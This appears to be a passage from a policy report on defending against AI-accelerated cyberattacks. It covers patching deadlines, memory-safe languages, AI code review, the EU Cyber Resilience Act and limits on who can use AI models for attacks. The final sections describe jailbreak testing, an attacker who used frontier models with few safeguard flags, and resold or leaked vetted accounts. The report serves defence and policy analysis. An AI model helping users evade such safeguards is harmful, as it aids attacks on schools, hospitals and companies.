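A deadline gives technicians a reason to interrupt other work and gives auditors something to check. CISA's deadline may also spread beyond government. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, notes that it doesn't bind insurers but may become their benchmark. WaterISAC passed the directive on to water utilities in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* and warned that the time available to patch will keep shrinking. Amazon wants deadlines measured in hours.

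Ranking flaws by known exploitation directs scarce effort to those that attackers already use, but a flaw gets priority only after someone has been attacked. In the PHP case, Trent gives the federal deadline as Thursday 29 October, eight days after the patch and 12 days after the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaw. An attacker as fast as the one in the PaperCut case would have finished long before then.

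The alternative is to rank flaws by predicted risk. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, published by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. It can flag a flaw before attackers first use it. But it is trained on past attacks, from when exploits took more effort to write, so it may underrate flaws in obscure products that agents can now attack easily.

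For the first day, a sector body could drop CISA's second question, whether anyone has exploited the flaw yet. Any flaw on an internet-facing system would then count as an emergency if attackers could automate its exploitation and gain total control of the system. This rule would have covered PaperCut from the first warning. It would also produce some false alarms, so it would work only if the other conditions kept the list short.

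### Automatic updates

Automatic updating suits organisations with no security staff, because it takes nobody's time and works at weekends. A bad update can break a service, which is the usual objection. Suppose that one update in 50 is bad and costs a school £500 in lost work, an average of £10 per update. If a break-in would cost £50,000, waiting is worse if it raises the chance of a break-in by more than one in 5,000. The answer would be different for a hospital system that doctors need to treat patients.

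Some updates are malicious. Moses reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to attacks on several popular software libraries, and a computer that installs every new version immediately would install a compromised one too. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice the problem. Routine updates can usually wait that long, but an urgent security fix for an internet-facing system can't.

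CERT-EU argues that organisations can't safely skip testing, a gradual rollout or a plan for undoing the update, but they can do all three faster. A company that manages websites for 50 schools could back them up, update two, check that the pages and logins work, and update the rest an hour later. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) describes using an existing inventory and update scripts to update more than 300 websites within 24 hours. Deniz was promoting the inventory tool, but the account fits what happened to people without one. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had taken effect.

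### Protection without a patch

When a patch doesn't exist or has to wait, a filter in front of the system can block requests that look like the exploit. Security staff call this virtual patching. It is especially useful for a sector because a filtering company can protect all of its customers within hours without touching their servers. Wordfence blocked more than 74,000 PHP2Shell exploit attempts and probes by 22 October.

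These rules work only until somebody finds a request that has the same effect but looks different, and an AI agent can keep trying variations without a break. Cloudflare was confident enough in its PHP rules to hold a public contest to get past them, and Deniz reports that an entrant succeeded. Changes to settings have similar limits. PHP's maintainers recommended switching off a feature that shows the progress of uploads, but warned that the temporary measures were not complete fixes.

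Taking the system off the internet is much more reliable. Deniz says the official advice in the PHP case was to take websites down until the patch arrived. Disconnecting a print server causes little disruption, but a website that nobody can visit is useless. A school could put up a plain copy of its pages on a server without PHP, but a web shop would lose its sales. The example's cut from 30% to 10% is therefore unrealistic for public websites. It is realistic for print servers, VPN login pages and administrators' tools, but only where staff have another way in.

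Restricting who can reach management pages is the best first step. *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes attacks on systems that control access to company networks, in one case before the flaw was public. It recommends the restriction because even well-maintained systems were at risk. The restriction has to be permanent because attackers, according to AWS, find potentially weak systems within 90 seconds and start trying to exploit them within three minutes. Those figures come from marketing for a security product, but a technician who reopens a server for an afternoon still shouldn't count on it going unnoticed.

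### Equipment and services that cannot stop

PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and other equipment whose owners may never have heard of it. Sanabria advised patching internet-facing websites first and treating the other equipment as low risk as long as untrusted networks could not reach it. Firewalls, such as the 24 that Corvin describes, often don't meet that condition because they sit directly on the internet.

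Owners of such equipment have to wait for its maker to release a fix, and some never get one. PHP's maintainers released ready-made fixes only for version 8.2 and later. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, they published code changes that someone had to build into a working program. Deniz mentions no fixes for older versions. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions.

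Hospitals and factories can't install some patches right away. A hospital may need the maker's approval before changing a scanner's software, and a factory may be able to stop its production line only twice a year. In the meantime, they can isolate the equipment. A scanner typically needs to send images to one archive and receive appointments from one scheduling system, so the hospital can block every other connection, including the internet and staff email. It can also keep the maker's remote access switched off except when an engineer is using it. An intruder who controls the archive can still reach the scanner, so the archive becomes the first machine to patch.

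Even a well-run organisation can fall behind when too many urgent fixes arrive. DShield's *Macfinger ClickFix campaign sends DownTheDRAIN infostealer for macOS*, a bulletin that also covers Microsoft's November updates, calls those updates part of an "AI-induced patch surge". If 12 urgent fixes arrive each week and a hospital can test and install 10, 26 are waiting after three months, and a new one joining the back of the queue waits more than two and a half weeks. If two of the 12 affect internet-facing systems, the hospital can install those first and let the others wait. If staff treated all 12 as equally urgent, the dangerous ones would be left in the queue.

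Hurried fixes can also seem to have worked when they haven't. A server can keep running the old PHP code after the update until somebody restarts it, so Trent advises restarting every PHP process. A patch can also be incomplete, as PaperCut's first one was. And no patch removes an intruder who is already inside. CISA therefore requires agencies with the most dangerous flaws to carry out what CyberScoop calls "forensic triage", a check for signs of an earlier break-in. After the PHP attacks, Amazon advised that such checks go back to at least 17 October, the date of the first known attempt.

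### Measuring a sector's exposure

Most organisations report the percentage of flaws they have patched, but an organisation can have a high percentage and still be easy to attack. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, criticises the claim "We patched 95% of critical CVEs this quarter" for this reason. The unpatched 5% may be on internet-facing servers. The percentage also covers only the machines the organisation scanned. If it scans 60% of its computers and has patched 95% of those, it can vouch for only 57% of the total. Tenable suggests reporting how many dangerous flaws an organisation fixed within the deadline and what share of its systems it monitored.

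A sector body can measure the danger more directly by scanning its members' systems from outside, once it has their permission and an up-to-date list of their internet addresses. The American directive is a useful model, because CISA (2026) requires agencies to accept its scans and confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter. Inside Privacy reports that agencies must also continuously identify and label every system reachable from the internet.

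When an urgent flaw appears, the sector body would scan every few hours and record how long each vulnerable system stays reachable after the first known exploit. Adding up these hours gives more weight to the systems that stay reachable longest. Suppose ten schools are exposed for six hours each and an eleventh for 30 days. The median is six hours, but the eleventh school accounts for 92% of the exposed time. Phoning that school would probably achieve more than emailing everyone again. If investigators later find an earlier attack, as Amazon did with PHP, the sector body should recalculate the hours from the new date.

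Scans from outside miss equipment inside the network, and they can report a server as vulnerable when its supplier has added the fix without changing the version number. The sector body should inspect the internal networks of a random sample of members. It can also hold a drill by naming a product without warning and asking every member whether they run it, where, and who can switch it off. If a quarter of the members can't answer by the next morning, a three-day deadline for installing fixes is at risk, and an exploit written within four hours would be ready before those members had located the product.

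## What software developers need to know and change

When developers remove a flaw before release, schools don't have to patch it within hours. To do this, developers mostly need to know which mistakes AI agents find easily and check for them before the software ships. A sector can encourage this by training programmers, changing their tools and default settings, or holding producers responsible for insecure products. The evidence is much stronger for better tools than for training.

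### Mistakes that agents find cheaply

Older scanners mostly compare code with a list of known bad patterns. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns that the strongest AI models can also reason about credentials, configurations and the ways programs call each other. It adds that developers can no longer dismiss low-risk flaws, because an attacker can chain several of them into a working exploit. The table gives four common mistakes, with examples from software a school might buy.

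| Mistake | Example | How to catch it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed key | The code of a public app contains the password to the pupil database | Search the code and all its earlier versions for keys, and replace any that turn up |
| Unprotected interface | A timetable app gets its data from a web address that answers anyone | Call every such address without logging in |
| Missing permission check | A parent changes one digit in a web address and sees another child's report | Log in as one user and request another user's records |
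| Memory error | A long file name overwrites the data stored next to it | Use a language that rules the error out, or bombard the program with random input |

### What training achieves

The best-known evidence on training is discouraging. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) reports that the proportion of catalogued vulnerabilities caused by memory errors had barely changed in over a decade, despite tools, guidance and training.

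The share of memory errors could have stayed constant even if training worked, because training that prevented every kind of flaw equally would have reduced the total without changing that share. Microsoft's interpretation also calls for some caution because it was arguing for a change of programming language. But it concluded that a safer language would reduce memory errors in ways that training had not, and a simple calculation suggests why. If programmers make one exploitable mistake in every 10,000 lines and a course halves that rate, a product with two million lines would still contain 100 such mistakes, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

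Training is more useful where no tool can determine the right answer. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, can't determine that parents are allowed to see only their own child's report. A software maker could measure the benefit by training a random half of its teams and counting the flaws in what each half releases over the next two years.

### Safer defaults

A better default protects programmers even when they forget what the course taught. If a web framework refuses every request unless the programmer has marked the page as public, forgetting to mark it locks out a legitimate user, who complains the same day. With the opposite default, forgetting to restrict a page shows it to strangers, and probably nobody notices. A code-hosting service can likewise reject any upload that appears to contain a key. These changes take little work in a new product. In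 an old one, someone must go through every page and decide who should see it.

### How memory-safe languages work

Operating systems, browsers and many devices run on code written in C or C++, which rely on the programmer to keep each instruction within the right part of memory. If a program reserves space for 255 characters and copies in 300, the last 45 overwrite whatever is next to that space. An attacker who chooses those 45 carefully may be able to take control of the program. A program can also keep using memory after releasing it, when that memory may already hold something else.

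Rust, a newer language for the same kinds of work, excludes these errors in several steps:

1. Each piece of data has one owner in the program. When the owner is no longer in use, the program frees the memory automatically, so the programmer cannot free it too early or twice.
2. Other parts of the program can borrow the data through a reference. The compiler rejects code in which a reference might outlast the data.
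3. Either one reference can change the data or any number can read it, but not both at once. This prevents two parts of the program from interfering with each other's changes.
4. Where the compiler can't tell in advance whether an access will stay within bounds, it adds a check. The overlong file name then stops the program and overwrites nothing.

Java, Python and C# exclude most of the same errors, largely by managing memory while the program runs, at some cost in speed.

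Several kinds of error remain possible in Rust. Some code has to do things that the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware. Programmers put this code in blocks marked "unsafe", where a mistake can still corrupt memory. Rust also doesn't prevent exposed keys or faulty logic. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, gives the example of an administrator's page that forgets to check whether the visitor is an administrator. A flaw that lets an attacker skip the login, like one of the two in PaperCut, is usually a logic error.

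### Results from Android

Google has published the most detailed figures from a large product. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell from over 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust, and left much of the old C and C++ in place.

Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in the C and C++ code. A rate based on a single case is very uncertain, but even five or six cases would give only about one per million. A more serious problem is that people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, so the true ratio is probably smaller than Google's "1000x".

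Unsafe blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, we would expect them to contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Google had found only one, and the age of the code alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

Rust also seems to save time. Google found that medium and large changes in Rust were about a quarter as likely as those in C++ to be rolled back after being merged, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Google compared changes of similar size, and many of the developers wrote both languages, but teams may have chosen Rust for the easier jobs.

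AI tools have since found bugs in Rust's standard library and compiler that can cause memory errors. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found in the library. A program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them, because the library's unsafe code wrongly relied on other code to behave correctly. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports a five-line safe program that reads memory it has already freed. About 178 similar problems in Rust remain open.

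These findings mean that "memory-safe" is a matter of degree. But they mostly concern odd code that a programmer would be unlikely to write by accident. One fix in the compiler or library also protects every program rebuilt with it. Kobzol also warns against comparing published vulnerability counts for Rust and C, because the two communities treat potential memory errors differently. Rust programmers consider a library faulty if safe code could misuse it to corrupt memory, whereas C programmers would often blame the program that misused it.

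AI makes it cheaper to translate old code into a memory-safe language. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading images, in Rust. Google tested the translation partly by differential fuzzing, feeding the same random inputs to both versions and looking for different results. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version ran as fast as the old one, but the translation still needed human oversight. A software maker with a limited budget should probably write new code in a memory-safe language and start translating old code with the parts that handle files or messages from strangers.

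### AI review before release

Most software teams have a second person read each change before it joins the product. AI has made that harder by producing so much code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year, and that many changes were getting only a quick skim. If output triples, flaws per line have to fall by two-thirds to keep the total number of flaws constant.

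Anthropic responded with a team of AI agents that reviews each code change. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others try to confirm each finding, and the system posts the confirmed bugs as comments, ranked by severity. According to Anthropic's documentation, the product doesn't block a change by itself, so a hurried developer can ignore the comments.

The company's own process for Claude Code is stricter. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) explains that before the wider AI review, Claude runs the tests and an agent with no memory of the earlier work reads the change. A separate security review or a failed automatic test can block the change.

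According to the news aggregator daily.dev, during Anthropic's internal use the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. The comments therefore seem worth reading, but these figures don't measure how many flaws the review missed.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding logic bugs, which break unwritten rules about how software should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automatic tools look for. Faisal reports that the researchers tested the methods on 21 bugs that developers had already patched. AI code review found 11. Asking the model to prove the program correct, and treating each failed step as a possible bug, found eight. When the researchers also supplied the rules that the code should obey, the proof method found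 all 21.

With only 21 bugs, the true detection rate for plain review could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters. The perfect score also overstates how well written rules would work in practice, because the researchers could look up what had gone wrong in each case, while a developer has to write the right rule before knowing about the bug. Even so, writing the rules down seems well worth the effort. A rule such as "No parent can read another child's report" takes a minute to write and gives a human or AI reviewer something definite to test.

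The review costs $15 to $25 per change, according to daily.dev. A firm that makes ten changes a week would pay about $8,000 to $13,000 a year, and one that makes 100 would pay ten times as much. A small firm could save money by reviewing only changes to logins, permissions and code that handles outside data.

Formal verification goes further than review by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A proof covers only the stated property, so a library can be proven free of memory errors and still send data to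 the wrong person.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, which makes the product a useful test of whether review can keep up with AI-written code. According to paddo, the number of changes merged into the product more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that developers later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would still have been 20% more reversals. Developers also reverse changes for many reasons besides security, and an unnoticed vulnerability doesn't lead to a reversal.

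Every AI reviewer in that process is Claude, so the author and reviewers may share blind spots. paddo checked personal logs of 51 changes that Claude had passed and a different model had then reviewed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%).

This is one developer's record, and not every serious bug is a security flaw. Another pass by Claude might also have found some of them. How much a second review adds depends on whether it misses the same bugs as the first. If one review finds 11 of 21 bugs and an equally effective second review misses bugs independently of the first, the two together find about 77%. If both miss the same bugs, the total stays at 52%. A software maker can measure the difference by planting known flaws in a test copy and comparing two reviews by the same model with reviews by two different models.

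### What the EU now requires of producers

A buyer can't easily see whether a maker has done any of this, so careful makers struggle to charge more for it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition of sale. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027.

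From then on, makers must design products to be secure and ship them with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must list each product's components, test regularly and provide security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* adds that products will carry the CE mark to show that they comply, and that some with an important security role may need an outside assessment before sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

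NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready* that disclosure was mostly voluntary before then. Makers report through a single online platform that ENISA runs. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for the main notification and 14 days for the last stage. For an exploited flaw, the 14 days start when a fix or workaround is available.

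Reporting alone would have changed little in the PaperCut case. The maker warned its customers a day after the first known attack, about two weeks before the reporting duty began, and the agents still broke into hundreds of servers. Mandatory reporting should help more with makers that would otherwise have stayed silent, if someone can handle the reports. ENISA said in July that it and national response teams might need more capacity.

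The design rules will probably matter more, but they bar makers from shipping a product with flaws they know about, which could discourage makers from looking. ENISA describes an organisation that went from about 80 catalogued vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 to around 500 a day once it used the strongest AI tools. The Act also requires makers to test their products, which is meant to stop them from deliberately staying ignorant of flaws. How well this works will depend on how much testing the authorities demand.

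### Small firms and volunteers

The strongest objection to the Act is that compliance has fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost €20,000, a firm with 20,000 customers can recover that by charging each €1, while one with 200 has to charge €100. ENISA itself sees a risk that small European makers won't be able to afford testing with the new AI models. Open-source maintainers have a stronger complaint than small firms, because they give their work away, often have no income from it and might stop publishing.

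The law addresses the maintainers' complaint mostly by exempting them. A volunteer who publishes code without any commercial activity has no duties under it. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use, have lighter duties and face no fines. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the platform "once applicable", which means from December 2027. A company that sells a product containing open-source code is responsible for checking that code. If the company finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. This could bring maintainers useful patches, but also more reports.

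Small firms get less relief. Authorities can't fine firms with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover for missing the 24-hour deadline, and these firms may use simpler technical documents. But they still have to meet the same design rules as large firms. This seems right in principle, because a flaw in a small firm's product harms a school just as much, but some small suppliers will probably leave the market or sell their businesses to larger ones.

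### A release checklist

A sector body can ask for the same things in its contracts before 2027, and from suppliers outside the EU. An assessor can check each item below without relying on the maker's word.

| Before release | How an assessor verifies it |
|---|---|
| The code and its history contain no working keys | Run a key scanner over both, then try to upload a dummy key |
| Every interface refuses strangers unless it is meant to be public | Compare the maker's list with a scan, and call each interface without logging in |
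| Users can reach only their own data | Create two accounts and request one's records from the other |
| New code is in a memory-safe language, and each exception has a reason and a named reviewer | Measure the share of unsafe, C and C++ code added since the last release, and inspect a sample |
| Someone other than the author, or a different AI model, has reviewed each risky change against written rules | Choose ten changes at random and read the records, including how the maker resolved serious findings |
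| The component list is complete | Compare it with the components in the finished program |
| Updates install easily, and support has a published end date | Install the previous version and watch it update |
| The maker can send an early warning within 24 hours | Report a harmless test flaw on a Friday evening and time the response |

If these checks take an assessor five days at £800 a day, assessing a product that 400 schools use costs £10 per school. The sector body should repeat the automatic checks at every release, since a careless update can put a key back into the code.

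## Limiting who can use AI models to attack

Insecure software will stay in use for years, but AI companies can make it harder to attack by controlling who uses their models and for what. This is difficult because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A technician checking whether an outsider could break into a school's print server sends much the same request as an intruder would. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that only the user's intent separates the two, and that nobody can judge intent from the request alone.

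### What an AI company can do

Before releasing a model, developers use refusal training to teach it to decline clearly malicious requests. OpenAI cites credential theft as an example. The model has little besides the conversation to judge a user's intent by, so it will refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests and can stop the main model from answering. They make mistakes, which matters most when a company is deciding whom to ban. Suppose one session in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a classifier flags 99% of attack sessions and 1% of honest ones. In a million sessions, it would flag 99 attacks and about 10,000 honest sessions. If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban about 100 honest users for each attacker, so someone has to review the evidence first.

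Monitoring many sessions together can reveal an attack that no single request would. This only works if the AI company keeps its customers' data for a while. Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its strongest models since June 2026, with some exemptions, and admits that this puts it at a disadvantage with customers.

In a staged release, a small group gets the model first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to "alpha testers", including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them. Vetted access lasts longer than a staged release and provides evidence, missing from the request itself, of who is asking and what they have permission to test.

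| Control | Information it uses | Cost to honest users | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | Refusals of legitimate security work | Harmful answers turn up in the company's logs or on an attacker's server |
| Classifiers | Requests, and sometimes answers | Blocked requests, or answers from a weaker model | Investigators find attacks that raised no flag, or honest users keep complaining |
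| Account checks | Identity documents and business records | Time and privacy | Banned users return under other names |
| Monitoring and bans | Activity over many sessions | Stored data and wrongful bans | Outsiders discover an attack before the company does |
| Staged release | The first group's experience | Waiting | Attackers get similar abilities before most defenders do |
| Vetted access | Proof of identity, work and permission | Paperwork and stricter security | A vetted account takes part in an attack |

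### How well the safeguards work

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it published the results of several tests of the model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that an outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards. In over 1,000 hours of testing, a public bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial.

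These are good results for the tests Anthropic describes, but real attackers don't stop after one request, and together they have far more than 1,000 hours. If finding a universal jailbreak took 10,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour test would have a 90% chance of missing it, while ten thousand people spending an hour each would have a 63% chance of finding it. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to find that its monitoring can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

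Evidence from a real attacker is less encouraging, though it concerns older models. Uren describes a man with limited skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security researchers OALABS reconstructed the case from the attacker's own files. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Both models date from late 2025, and even the later Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. A similar count from an attack that used a current model would be more useful than another laboratory test.

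The stronger safeguards also hinder honest users. Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but that is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. A hospital's security analyst would trigger them much more often.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. Any paying customer can use Fable, whose safeguards pass many cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos has looser safeguards for cyber work and is available only to vetted users. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both cost $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output, so a customer can't get the extra abilities by paying more.

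On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model as capable as Mythos. A week later, its judgement had changed and it released Fable 5, the first Fable model. The work on safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but such a quick change is a reason to want outside tests before relying on a developer's assurance.

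Restricting only the top model would also achieve little, because the next one down is nearly as good. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on the CVE Rediscovery benchmark and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% without its safeguards. So Anthropic puts cyber safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models too, and vetted users can have them loosened.

### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two. The table gives the rules at the start of December 2026.

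| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry tier | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and adults applying individually |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities, on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Similar defensive work, with fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol |
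| Higher tiers | Red Team Access for authorised attack tests (up to 75 users); Specialized Access for tests of systems such as power grids (up to 25) | Daybreak Red for advanced testing, with fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Who can apply for those | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Stored data | Required, with some exemptions; staff can review automatic safety flags | Approval brings no exemption from data storage |
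| Use for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed; a separate partner programme exists |

Anthropic gives the entry tier its strongest model but limits the tasks, so it relies heavily on classifiers to distinguish checking a flaw from attacking with it. OpenAI mostly reserves its strongest models' extra abilities for the higher tier, which makes it less reliant on classifiers but leaves small defenders with weaker tools.

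Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers. An individual shows a photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back within two days. A small testing firm that applies for Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation must show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and has done recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

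Some organisations can't get access, however good their applications are. Anthropic considers whether the laws an applicant is subject to could force it to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A sector body outside the United States should find out early whether its members and their main suppliers qualify.

### Attackers who use open-weight models

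The main objection to these limits is that attackers can use open-weight models, whose makers can neither monitor nor ban users. The PaperCut attacker's agents, for example, ran on a DeepSeek model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and would rather governments put the effort into better security.

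The objection is decisive only where open-weight models are already good enough. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate. Both report the lag, which is the time since a closed model first reached the same level.

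| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Internal tests |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 70 short tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Intrusions into simulated networks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Its own index of cyber ability |

The methods differ too much to show whether the lag has grown since July. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The law firm Ropes & Gray repeats a report that a Chinese open-weight model released in June matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. If that model was GLM-5.2, the claim is hard to reconcile with the direct tests, although finding vulnerabilities is only part of an attack.

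Restricting access to a closed model delays attackers for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent in March or April 2027. This is consistent with the NCSC's expectation that open-weight models will reach such a level during 2027. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large jump that the leading closed models made in April 2026. Another company could also release a strong closed model with poor safeguards, which would end the delay early.

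For some tasks, restricting closed models no longer delays attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Such restrictions won't protect an organisation that is slow to patch. They help more against attacks on well-secured networks, such as AISI's Zero Energy range, where only the latest models have succeeded. When open-weight models catch up, these attacks may also become cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although DeepSeek's model made less progress.

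Six months is long enough for some defences. If half of the remaining organisations install a fix every 43 days, only about 5% will still lack it after six months. But that is too short to fix shared software at the present pace. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Schools can't replace all their old servers in six months either. The restriction is therefore worth having, provided that defenders treat its end as a deadline.

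### Resold accounts

The NCSC has found that attackers also buy access to closed models through illegal resellers. A reseller sends many customers' requests through accounts it has stolen or opened under false names. The AI company sees the account holder's details, not the real user's, and a ban removes only one of the reseller's accounts. Attackers pay for this access, which suggests that closed models still offer them something that free ones don't.

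A vetted account would be much more useful to an attacker than resold access to an ordinary Fable account, which still comes with Fable's classifiers. OpenAI prohibits reselling or proxying Daybreak access. Rules won't deter a thief, so OpenAI and Anthropic also add technical barriers. Users of GPT-6 Cyber can connect only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic's higher tiers require phishing-resistant logins, devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff. From 15 December its entry tier will stop accepting long-lived access keys, which are easy to steal and reuse.

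Some vetted accounts will probably leak anyway. If 1,000 organisations had 75 vetted users each and one account in 10,000 leaked every year, attackers would gain seven or eight accounts a year. A company that admits ten times as many organisations should expect ten times as many leaks, unless its checks improve. It therefore matters how quickly the company detects misuse, such as someone using a hospital security team's account to test a bank's systems.

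### Small defenders and open-source projects

A second objection is that restriction helps large firms and leaves everyone else without the best tools, and this creates the pressure to admit more users. The early numbers support the objection. Project Glasswing had grown to only about 200 partners by June, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access. If 200,000 needed access, about one in 1,000 had it. OpenAI opened its programme more widely, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* reports that it expanded to "thousands of individuals and organizations" with the GPT-5.4 Cyber model.

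Anthropic replies that most defenders need the model's results, not access to the model. It argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific product, such as a patch or an alert, and can't give the model their own instructions. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos scan their code and suggest fixes in this way. Security firms can apply to use Mythos for their clients as long as the clients receive only finished work. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves, but by December it was accepting some, if the product is for defence and hides the model's raw output.

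Giving suppliers access to restricted models is a fairly good option for schools and clinics. A school with one part-time technician would gain little from direct access to Mythos, but it would gain a lot if the maker of its print server and the company that manages its computers both had access. These suppliers can pass on the benefit without any school applying. The sector body can ask both suppliers which access programme they belong to and what they use the access for.

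The answer is weaker for small software makers and volunteers, who have to understand a flaw in order to fix it. Open-source maintainers on a paid plan can apply as individuals for Anthropic's entry tier, which covers checking whether a flaw is real. But they have joined months after the large firms, and they need time to do the work more than they need another tool. Small makers outside the favoured countries may get nothing. Each staged release adds to the disadvantage, because the last to get access have the least of the six months left.

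### The US government's part in 2026

Until the summer, American companies decided for themselves who got early access to their models. They also voluntarily gave some models to government testers, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI provided to CAISI and AISI. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order also directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The order's text rules out any mandatory licence.

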